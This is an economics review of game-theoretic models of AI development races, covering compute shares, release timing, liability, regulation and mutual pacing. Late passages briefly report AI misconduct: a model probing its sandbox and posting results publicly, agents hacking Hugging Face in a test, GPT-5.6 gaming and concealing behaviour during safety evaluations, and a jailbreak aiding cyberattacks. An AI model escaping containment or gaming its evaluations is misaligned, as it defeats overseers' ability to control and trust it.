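Each developer chooses a share $x$ of its compute for capability research and keeps to it throughout the takeoff period. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. In the baseline, a larger research share brings an earlier finishing date $T(x)$ but also a higher cumulative hazard $H(x)$. Developer $n$ maximises

$$U_n = e^{-\bar H} \times e^{-rT(x_n)} \times (B + \Pi p_n), \qquad \bar H = \frac{H(x_1) + \dots + H(x_N)}{N}.$$

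The first factor is the probability that none of the $N$ developers causes a catastrophe, which would leave them all with nothing. Dividing by $N$ means adding developers doesn't by itself add danger. The second factor discounts later profits at $r = 0.25$ percent a month. In the brackets, $B$ is what a surviving developer is worth without the prize, $\Pi$ is the prize for commercial leadership, and $p_n$ is the developer's chance of winning it. Gan sets the prize at three times $B$.

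That chance depends on how early each developer finishes:

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T(x_n)}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T(x_m)}}.$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer that is a year ahead of two tied rivals therefore wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three were tied. If all three finished a month earlier, their odds would stay the same, but each would have taken more risk.

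### When a developer accepts another month

Let $V$ be the reduction in cumulative hazard if every developer finishes one month later. With half of all compute in research, $V$ is about 0.083. $V$ shrinks as developers slow down, because they know more about safety by the time they reach the dangerous levels.

A common rule, which binds every developer at once, delays everyone equally and leaves the odds of winning unchanged. The only cost is a month's discounting, so developers acting together would accept the delay if

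$$V \ge r.$$

A developer that delays alone pays the same $r$ but removes only $V/N$ of hazard, because its own models account for only one $N$th of the total. The other developers become safer too, but it ignores their gain. If speed won no prize, it would accept the month if $V/N \ge r$, or

$$V \ge Nr.$$

When speed does win a prize, delay also costs the developer some of its chance. With three level developers, a month's head start raises that chance by $\kappa \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23$, or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is $3B$, so this is worth $0.05B$. The developer expects $2B$ in all, so the month is worth 2.5 percent of its stake. In general, the gain is $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. Adding this to $r$ and multiplying by $N$ gives the condition for a racing developer:

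$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

The three thresholds are 0.25, 0.75 and 8.3 percent a month. Of the 8.3 percent, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from indifference to the other developers' losses and 7.5 from the contest. None of the thresholds includes the public's losses, so even the common rule reflects only the developers' interests.

### What the race does to speed and risk

| Situation | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
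|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule almost stops capability research while safety knowledge builds up. The takeoff still ends because compute keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months, compute has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than the developer's entire stock at the start. Nobody knows whether compute could grow this fast for nearly six years, especially if research no longer drove demand.

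Foreign competition would probably end such a long slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. The rule that limits the delay to 12 months is therefore more realistic, but it lowers the risk by only 28 percentage points, compared with 69 for the unlimited rule.

A one-year delay may not require a research share as low as 7.7 percent. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research, by a year. In Gan's equations, a cut from 50 to 15 percent gives a delay of only about 7 months. Part of the difference arises because Larsen and Dean's example starts with capability research at 64 percent of compute, and a cut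 from 64 to 15 percent would give about 9 months in Gan's equations.

Each developer races harder when there are more of them, because each takes a smaller share of the hazard into account and has more rivals to take the prize from. The racing threshold is 5.0 percent a month with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. If each developer instead brings its own fixed hazard, adding a fourth makes the others slightly more careful, but total risk still rises with each developer added, from one to five. Polborn's opposite result came from assuming that only the strongest technology matters, whereas Gan adds the developers' hazards together.

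### Why rivalry has no single share

If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If developers also counted one another's losses, it would fall to 6 percent. By this measure, the contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule.

Reversing the order gives a very different answer. If each developer first has to count all the harm that its speed does to the others, the racing threshold falls from 8.3 to 2.75 percent a month, research falls to 3.1 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 33 percent. Ending the contest then lowers the risk to 6 percent. This drop is only 39 percent of the gap.

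The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private benefit of speed, including the better odds of winning, were three times as large. Removing either force therefore eliminates most of the speed they cause together, so the larger share is attributed to whichever is removed first. The average of the two orders, 65 percent, is a fairer summary than 91 percent, though averaging is still a convention. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, rivalry's share is 69 or 20 percent, depending on the order, and the average is 44 percent.

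### Safer methods, faster racing

When developers are racing, they offset part of the benefit of extra safety research by speeding up. Suppose a regulator raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. If capability research stayed at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But the extra knowledge protects developers at any speed, so another month of delay removes less hazard than before. $V$ drops below the racing threshold, and developers speed up until they are using every chip not reserved for safety, so the risk falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would bring it to 4 percent.

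More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it yielded 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would be 63 percent at an unchanged speed. But racing developers would raise their research share to 61 percent, which would bring the risk to 66 percent. Across the higher yields that Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement. The White House accord could lose some of its benefit in this way, because it provides for safety audits but leaves speed to each firm.

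### If everyone published everything

Gan also considers an extreme form of openness, in which every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. They then share one frontier and finish together, so no developer can use research to beat the others to the prize.

It also removes the externality between developers. When one of three developers does more research, it brings the shared finishing date forward and raises the shared hazard, each by a third as much as if all three had done so. The developer therefore weighs a third of the industry's danger against a third of the time saved. The thirds cancel, leaving $V = r$, the same condition as under a common rule. Average research falls to 0.06 percent of compute without anyone having to limit it.

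Real releases fall short of this in three ways. Developers publish late, and at Gan's value of $\kappa$ even a three-month head start multiplies the odds against a rival by 1.25. They also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to race on it. Finally, foreign rivals can read the published findings.

The AI Futures Project applies the same incentive more narrowly. It would require developers to reserve a minimum share of compute for safety research and publish the results, with limited exceptions. A developer that used the reserved chips for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Developers could still race on their remaining chips, but regulators wouldn't have to decide which experiments count as safety research. For now, the group is wary of asking American developers alone to publish everything.

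### What one developer's restraint achieves

If one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06 percent and its rivals don't react, the risk falls from 75 to about 61 percent. In Gan's baseline, the rivals respond by cutting their own research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This total reduction of 18 points is 27 percent of what a rule holding all three developers to 0.06 percent would achieve. If the one developer cuts its research only to 5 or 10 percent, it achieves 28 or 30 percent of what a common rule at that level would.

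The rivals slow down because each now has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. A month's head start is worth about 2.25 percent of a rival's stake instead of 2.5 percent. If the prize were smaller, rivals would instead speed up in response to a small act of restraint. The developer that holds back reduces its own chance of winning from one in three to about one in a hundred.

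Actual restraint has been much milder. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using new models to develop their successors. According to Lifland, keeping up this wait throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

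### Which results hold up

Gan assumes the 50 percent research share and chooses $\kappa$ so that racing developers settle on it. The model therefore can't confirm that rivalry drives them. In the model, impatience and the externality between developers supply only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, and Gan attributes the remainder to the contest. Some of that remainder could equally reflect developers who doubt the danger or want AI's benefits sooner.

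Gan's discount rate, about 3 percent a year, also makes rivalry look more important. At the 20 percent a year that a young company's investors may want, $r$ is about 1.5 percent a month and $Nr$ about 4.6 percent. Developers would put more than 8 percent of their compute into research even with no prize for speed, and the risk would be about 49 percent. Removing the contest first would close only about half of the gap, instead of 91 percent.

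The assumed danger matters just as much. If the risk at full speed is 15 percent instead of 25, rivalry's share of the speed drops from 69 to 35 percent when rivalry is the first factor removed. Below about 11.8 percent risk, impatience and the externality alone push research past 50 percent. At the 5 to 10 percent that surveys of AI researchers suggest, rivalry isn't needed to explain the assumed speed. Gan considers 25 percent a cautious low-end assumption, because those surveys don't ask about a takeoff at full speed.

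The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Each month of exposure is then so dangerous that a developer whose rivals choose 50 percent would do better to either almost stop or use every available chip. A takeoff this short is plausible. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Unless AI had already fully automated software engineering by then, that would mean a takeoff of less than 14 months. The contest still matters in such cases. If Gan keeps $\kappa$ at 0.075, developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race with 95 percent of their compute.

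The value of waiting is based on the AI Futures Project's guess that enforced risk limits would cut the danger to 40 percent. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the same group's blog, Westover (2026) doubts that such limits would work and expects auditors to approve dangerous models because nobody knows how to show that a very capable model is safe. If the danger under such limits were above about 49 percent, no value of $\kappa$ would produce the assumed race.

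Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers, which could bias its results in either direction. Developers in the model give up no income when they move chips from customers to research, so it understates the cost of racing. But better AI models also bring in more revenue from customers along the way, which gives developers a reason to hurry apart from the final prize.

Despite these weaknesses, racing remains faster and more dangerous than a common rule in all of Gan's reported variations with a full-speed risk of at least 25 percent. When Gan changes one input at a time, removing the contest first closes 69 to 96 percent of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the share falls below half only when the full-speed risk is 25 percent. But Gan assumes in these checks that the common rule lasts as long as the developers want it, and doesn't test whether it could survive competition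 from a foreign rival.

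## When to release a system that may be unsafe

A developer with a new system can release it at once or test it first. With early release, customers start paying sooner and find faults that testers miss, but those faults may harm them and other people. Testing prevents some of that harm, though a rival may take the market in the meantime. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes this choice in a two-period model, first for a developer with no rivals.

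### When one developer chooses as society would

A safe system earns the developer a profit $B$ in each period and gives customers a surplus $C$, the benefit they get beyond the price. An unsafe one does harm $D$, of which the developer pays $L$ in liability. The developer's choice matches society's only if

$$\frac{D-L}{L} = \frac{C}{B}.$$

The left side is the harm to others per dollar of liability, and the right side is the benefit to others per dollar of profit. Suppose the profit is $1 billion, the surplus $3 billion and the harm $40 billion. Liability should then be $10 billion, which makes both sides equal to 3. Over a single period, the developer would release if the chance $u$ that the system is unsafe were below 1/11, or 9.1 percent. The limit is the same for society, which would gain $4 billion if the system were safe and lose $40 billion if it were not. If the developer had to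 pay the full $40 billion, it would refuse any risk above 2.4 percent, because it would bear all the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit. For a harm of $80,000 trillion, liability should be $20,000 trillion, which no developer could pay.

With two periods, the developer also has to consider what it will learn. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and the developer can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period. If it waits, it gives up a period's profit, and its tests catch a share $\beta$ of unsafe systems. If both periods count equally, its expected profits are

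$$\text{release now: } 2(1-u)B - uL, \qquad \text{test first: } (1-u)B - u(1-\beta)L.$$

With a test that catches 80 percent of unsafe systems, the developer releases at once if the risk is below 11 percent, tests first if it is between 11 and 33 percent, and never releases if it is higher. If the test catches less than half of unsafe systems, testing first is never the best choice. At a risk of 15 percent, for example, the developer would wait for the 80 percent test, but would release at once if the only available test caught 40 percent.

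### Fear of missing out

Now suppose two developers, A and B, each have a system with a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and the two risks are independent. The whole market is worth $1 billion a period, and liability for serving all of it with an unsafe system is also $1 billion. Developers that release together split the market and the liability. One that releases a safe system first keeps 80 percent of the market if the other joins later. Testing takes one period and catches every unsafe system. The table shows expected profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

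| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | 349, 349 | 288, 310 |
| **A releases now** | 310, 288 | 299, 299 |

This is an assurance game with two equilibria, one in which both developers test and one in which both release and earn less. A developer that releases alone expects to lose $100 million in the first period and gain $61 million from its head start. If its rival also releases, they split the first-period loss, so each loses only $50 million. Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

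Similar technology makes the race harder to avoid. A head start is valuable only if both systems prove safe, because otherwise the two don't compete. Both are safe 20 percent of the time if the risks are independent, but 45 percent of the time if the systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. In the second case, the head start is worth $135 million. That exceeds the $100 million loss, so each developer releases its system regardless of what the other does. This turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer earns $175 million instead of the $225 million it would have earned if both had tested. Choi and colleagues think this case is increasingly relevant because so many AI products derive from a few similar models.

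The fear of missing out depends on the doubtful assumption that a developer with half the market bears half the liability. This assumption is reasonable for accidents that increase with the number of users, but an AI that escaped human control might do as much damage with half as many customers. In the example with independent risks, both developers would test before release if each bore the full $1 billion liability.

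The 55 percent risk is so high because liability is only as large as profit. If liability were ten times profit, the two developers could gain by delaying when the risk was just above 9 percent.

### Waiting for the other to go first

When tests are imperfect, a developer can also learn from its rival's release. Suppose the risk is 65 percent, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and tests catch 70 percent of unsafe systems. If both developers release, each expects to earn $25 million. If only one releases, it expects to lose $20 million, while the other waits, learns from the outcome and expects to earn $70 million. So both wait and expect about $9 million each, although each would expect more if both released.

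The general model passes through three regimes as the technology gets riskier. The boundaries below assume that liability equals profit and that the first mover has an 80 percent market share.

| Chance that a system is unsafe | Possible distortion |
|---|---|
| 50 to 62% | Both release too early |
| 62 to 73% | Too few release early |
| Above 73% | None, since nobody would release early |

Below 50 percent, releasing immediately is profitable even without the value of learning, so both release immediately. In the two middle ranges, the distortion appears only for some combinations of test quality and similarity. The table also assumes that developers coordinate on the better equilibrium when there are two. Fear of missing out can cause a race even in the range where too few would otherwise release.

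These distortions are measured against what would maximise the developers' joint profit. If the harm to others is large enough and both periods count equally, society is best off if both developers wait. The public then loses nothing when each developer waits for the other, but an immediate release at a 40 percent risk could be a disaster even though it maximises the developers' joint profit. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) models a race to release first and finds that firms always release before the social optimum.

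### Learning from time or from use

How long society should wait depends on how it learns about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the passage of time reveals it, however few people use the technology. In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After $t$ quiet years, the chance that it is still to come is

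$$\mu(t) = \frac{0.2\,e^{-0.05t}}{0.2\,e^{-0.05t} + 0.8},$$

which is about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. If the disaster comes, half of the sectors using the technology can't give it up, and the yearly damage is one to five times what they produce with it.

Society should adopt the new technology first in the least dangerous sectors, then in the others at an increasing pace. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the first sectors adopt it after about 18 years and the last after a little over 40. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption takes nearly 60 years. Faster progress justifies a longer wait because the damage grows with the technology's power, while the benefits lost to a delay are small compared with those still to come.

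Firms that ignore part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too early, and sometimes in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which may be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A single tax rate can't correct the order, so they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

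Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI. Let $b$ be the benefit of full use in each of two equally important periods, $d$ the damage if AI is harmful and $\mu$ the probability that it is. If society can stop using a harmful technology, it should adopt fully at once when

$$\mu < \frac{2b}{d+b}.$$

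(The condition printed in the draft has a sign error, which this version corrects from its derivation.) Suppose adoption brings a benefit of $1 billion and has a 26 percent chance of causing $4 billion in damage. Without learning, adoption isn't worthwhile, because the expected damage of $1.04 billion exceeds the benefit. With learning, society expects to lose $40 million in the first period but has a 74 percent chance of gaining $1 billion in the second.

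If society can't undo adoption, full use would lose $80 million over the two periods. Society should still adopt in about 47 percent of cases, which gives it a good chance of discovering the harm without committing everyone to it. If the probability of harm is 20 percent, society should hold back a third, although it would adopt fully if it could learn nothing. The table shows how learning affects early adoption.

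| Source of learning | Adoption can be undone | Adoption can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower if AI already looks worthwhile, otherwise sometimes faster |
| Time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower if AI already looks worthwhile, otherwise no change |

The two papers' advice differs mainly because one assumes that developers can learn how safe a system is by waiting, and the other assumes that they can learn this only from its use. Which assumption is right depends on the type of harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model helps with making a toxin, but they probably can't show how chatbots will change the way a generation of students learns. Learning from use is a poor way to find out about the risk of a disaster that nobody could recover from, because there might be no clear evidence until the disaster happens.

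Both papers also treat AI as a single technology that either will or won't prove harmful, so society becomes more confident in AI as time passes without trouble, whether it is using the technology or waiting. But developers replace their best models every few months, and a year without trouble from one model is limited evidence that a much stronger successor is safe.

### When developers and regulators disagree

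A developer may release early because it believes its system is safe. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what a regulator should do if it is more worried than the developer and can't observe the developer's beliefs.

Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and might do $10 billion of harm to other people. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20 percent and the developer at 2 percent. If the developer has to pay only for harm that occurs, it expects to pay $200 million and releases the system, although the regulator expects $2 billion of damage. A $2 billion tax charged before release would prevent this. But a tax can't reliably produce the right amount of testing on a limited group of users. Optimistic developers want larger tests than pessimistic developers do, so a single tax rate makes some tests too large and others too small. A rate tailored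 to each developer's beliefs would reward developers for pretending to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose regulation in two stages. The regulator first allows a full release or limits it to a set number of test users, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each tests on as many users as the limit allows, and the regulator gets the test it wants without knowing what developers believe. This outcome is ideal only by the regulator's own estimate of the danger, so a regulator that is too fearful would still block useful systems.

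### Can a developer take a release back?

The case for learning from a release is much weaker if the developer can't withdraw the system. In the one-developer example, an immediate release at a 10 percent risk earns an expected $800 million, and testing first earns $700 million. If an unsafe system kept doing harm in the second period, the immediate release would lose an expected $200 million.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as events in June 2026 showed. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the American government restricted it three days later because a jailbreak (a way around its safeguards) helped with cyberattacks. Anthropic fixed the problem and restored access on 1 July. This is close to what Gans has in mind, since the restriction came only after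 the release. But withdrawing a model can't recover data that an attacker has already stolen with it.

A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model that proves dangerous, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* describes the open release of Kimi K3, which Moonshot presents as competitive with leading Western systems on some measures. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models, which would reduce the first mover's advantage, but their economic model assumes that developers can withdraw unsafe systems.

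Harm can also happen before release. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI also describes a model that was supposed to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted to a public GitHub page.

In Choi and colleagues' model, waiting to release a system carries no danger. At a 20 percent risk in the one-developer example, testing first is worth $400 million. If an unsafe system had a one-in-four chance of causing the full liability during the tests, that value would fall to zero, and the developer would have no reason to finish the system. Rules that apply only at release would not cover the risk during testing.

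### Testing time and release dates in 2025 and 2026

Evidence of a race emerged in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its o3 model. GPT-4 had been tested for six months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter.

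This fits the theory, because GPT-4 had no equal when it came out, while o3 had close rivals. But two models from one company don't establish a trend, and testers may need less time for a model that resembles its predecessors. Public records can't settle the matter, because many developers never disclose how long outside evaluators had access before release, as miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects the known periods.

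In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, the version of its model without Fable's safeguards, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues see this as the kind of limited test that their model predicts, though a developer can also have commercial reasons to restrict access. A limited release can also give defenders a head start. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that uses early access to repair its software before attackers get the same AI. A longer head start makes the bank safer but delays the benefits for everyone else.

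In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that its safeguard testing for the model had been more intensive than for any earlier release and was continuing during a limited preview. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that the government cleared the model on 26 June and that it went live on 9 July. Because the government had restricted access, the delay is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done on its own. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that the United States could lose its lead if American releases were slowed by even a month, which is the first-mover argument applied to nations.

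More testing helps only if the tests are informative. Callahan reports that three outside evaluators found evidence of GPT-5.6 reasoning about its safety tests and concealing its behaviour. According to eWeek (2026), METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. If models learn to hide their faults, $\beta$ falls, and a developer that cares only about profit has less reason to wait for the results.

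A public release may also reveal less than the theory assumes. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and passed others to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

There is less evidence that developers wait for one another. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 came after the restriction of Fable 5, so OpenAI could learn from a jailbreak that had worked on a rival's model. But government restrictions can explain this order just as well, and neither company has said it held back a model to see what happened to the other's.

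## When rivals restrain each other

Most of the race models so far leave out the chance that a developer slows down because its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold each other to a safe pace without help from a government.

### Pacing without a government

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability $A$ grows at that speed. Safety, which stands for alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do. The firms face no danger while the more capable firm's $A$ is at or below the safety level. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because the AI models already built remain dangerous until safety catches up with them.

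Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_1 - \beta A_2}.$$

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate $\beta$. If both race, each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha - \beta$.

Suppose the two firms start level with each other and with safety. They can both race forever, or both move at speed $g$ and never run any risk. With a constant hazard $\lambda$ above the safety level and a discount rate $r$, the two plans are worth the following multiples of a year's current profit:

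$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r + \lambda - (\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Pacing is therefore worth more if

$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

If joint racing raises profits by 10 percent a year and $g$ is 0.4, pacing firms grow by 4 percent a year. They give up 6 percentage points of growth, so pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard exceeds 6 percent a year. At a hazard of 8 percent and a discount rate of 20 percent, pacing is worth 6.25 years of current profit and racing is worth 5.56.

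This comparison counts only the firms' own profits. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, both firms would rather race, although racing carries a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years.

The cutoff also depends heavily on how fast the market is growing. If profits under joint racing grew fivefold in a year, as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic recently did, developers would gain from pacing only if the hazard exceeded about 97 percent a year, which is a 62 percent chance of disaster within the year. The model doesn't strictly apply to such a boom, because it assumes that growth lasts forever and stays below the discount rate. But it suggests that developers will find restraint hardest when their sales are growing fastest.

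### Why racing can continue above 6 percent

Even when both firms would earn more by pacing, they may keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh compare the racing strategy, under which a firm always moves at full speed, with the pacing strategy. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may race for a while but then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety both move at speed $g$. If they are level with each other but ahead of safety, they pause, unless safety is so far behind that they prefer to keep racing.

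A strategy counts as an equilibrium here only if it is each firm's best choice from every position, including positions the firms would not normally reach. Pacing is an equilibrium at or above the 6 percent cutoff. Racing stops being one only when the hazard exceeds

$$(1-g)\,\alpha.$$

If a firm's own progress adds 15 percent a year to its profit and its rival's progress takes away 5 percent, the upper cutoff is 9 percent.

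| Hazard above the safety level | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 6% a year | Racing |
| 6% to 9% a year | Both |
| Above 9% a year | Pacing |

The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that cuts its speed from 1 to 0.4 loses 9 points of growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets 3 points back, because the rival takes less of its business. At a hazard of 8 percent, slowing together is worthwhile, but a leader that slows while its rival races gives up 9 points of growth to avoid an 8 percent hazard. A firm that is tied with a racing rival gains even less by slowing, since the rival will pass the safety level anyway.

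Above a hazard of 9 percent, a leader would slow down even if it knew that its rival never would. Nobody can then believe that both firms will race in every situation, so the racing equilibrium disappears. Fiercer competition raises this threshold. If a firm's own progress added 30 percent and its rival's took away 20 percent, joint growth would still be 10 percent, but racing could continue up to a hazard of 18 percent.

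Firms may also refuse to pause if safety has fallen too far behind. At a hazard of 8 percent and a discount rate of 20 percent, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 13 months. If it would take longer, they prefer to keep racing and accept the danger.

Faster safety progress helps because firms give up less by keeping to its pace. At $g = 0.7$, the two cutoffs fall to 3 and 4.5 percent. In Gan's model, by contrast, racing developers use up part of any safety improvement by going faster. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress doesn't always end the race. Racing can remain an equilibrium when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as the firms get further ahead of safety.

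All of this assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on where the safety level is. That is a strong assumption, because forecasters disagree widely about the danger. A firm that believes the hazard is 3 percent will race, and a worried rival can't dissuade it by pausing.

### When progress is hidden

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice for months that a developer has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag $L$ between building a model and deploying it. Each firm's strategy is to pace as long as it sees its rival pacing, and to race forever otherwise. A firm that cheats can race unseen for a time $L$, building a lead of $(1-g)L$ that it keeps after its rival responds.

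At the hazard of 8 percent used above, cheating is worthwhile only if the lag exceeds about six and a half years. At 6.2 percent, just above the lower cutoff, a lag of about five months is enough. Above the upper cutoff, pacing continues however long the lag. The lag also matters more in a faster industry. If growth, hazard and impatience were all ten times as high, the threshold of six and a half years would fall to about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the firms, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

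However, faster news does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point. Once one firm stops there, the other would gain by stopping too, so either can stop first knowing that the other will follow.

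If news travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. But in the paper's main example, where the hazard is 100 percent a year, this requires an average delay of more than 15 years. A lack of trust is a more plausible obstacle. If each firm thinks its rival has a 10 percent chance of being rational and a 90 percent chance of never stopping, the paper's formulas give the following results for the same example.

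| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | What two rational firms may do |
|---|---|
| 24 months | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| 15 months | Both race forever |
| Less than 10 months | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

Cutting the delay from 24 to 15 months makes things worse because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither stops. If the delay is shorter still, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will soon notice and follow. More trust has a similar effect. If each firm put the chance that its rival is rational at 20 percent, even a delay of 24 months would be short enough to rule out endless racing.

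In these two models, firms learn whether a rival is still moving. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask what happens when firms learn how capable a rival is. They adapt Armstrong and colleagues' race model so that a small lead makes victory more likely but not certain.

Learning how close a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. Firms that discover they are far apart compete less, because neither has much to gain from taking risks, whereas firms that don't know where they stand keep taking them in case the race is close. But firms that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, this harm outweighs the benefit and secrecy is safer. Openness is often safer when luck plays a larger part.

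Emery and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety affects overall risk more. Losers tend to be the less capable firms, which take more chances. Each firm is also tempted to leave safety work to the other.

Rivals learn from a published benchmark score how far a developer has got, which may lead two close competitors to speed up. If rivals can confirm that a developer has stopped a training run, they can stop their own in return. A policy of openness could therefore start by disclosing how fast developers are moving, and be more careful about revealing exactly who is ahead.

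### A race in rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied restraint in a simpler game, which they could also give to people to play. In *To regulate or not*, two developers choose in each round whether to work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is $s$ times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but a developer that always works unsafely has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out its gains. The first to complete a set number of rounds wins a prize, and the two share it if they tie.

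If the prize is large and close, the small earnings along the way hardly matter. Suppose that it is worth 100 for each round that a safe developer needs to reach it, and that unsafe work is one and a half times as fast. A developer's average payoff per round is then

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | $150(1-p)$ | $75(1-p)$ |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if $p$ is above $1 - 1/s$, or 33 percent. But Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whichever strategy is earning more. In a population split evenly between the two, safe work earns more only if $50 + 0$ exceeds $225(1-p)$. In general, this requires

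$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s},$$

or 78 percent in the example. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would all be better off working safely, yet unsafe work takes over.

This middle range contains two games. Up to 67 percent, a developer gains by working unsafely even against a safe rival, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. From 67 to 78 percent, a developer does best by matching its rival, as in an assurance game. Unsafe work still spreads there because it is the better choice for a developer that doesn't know what its rival will do.

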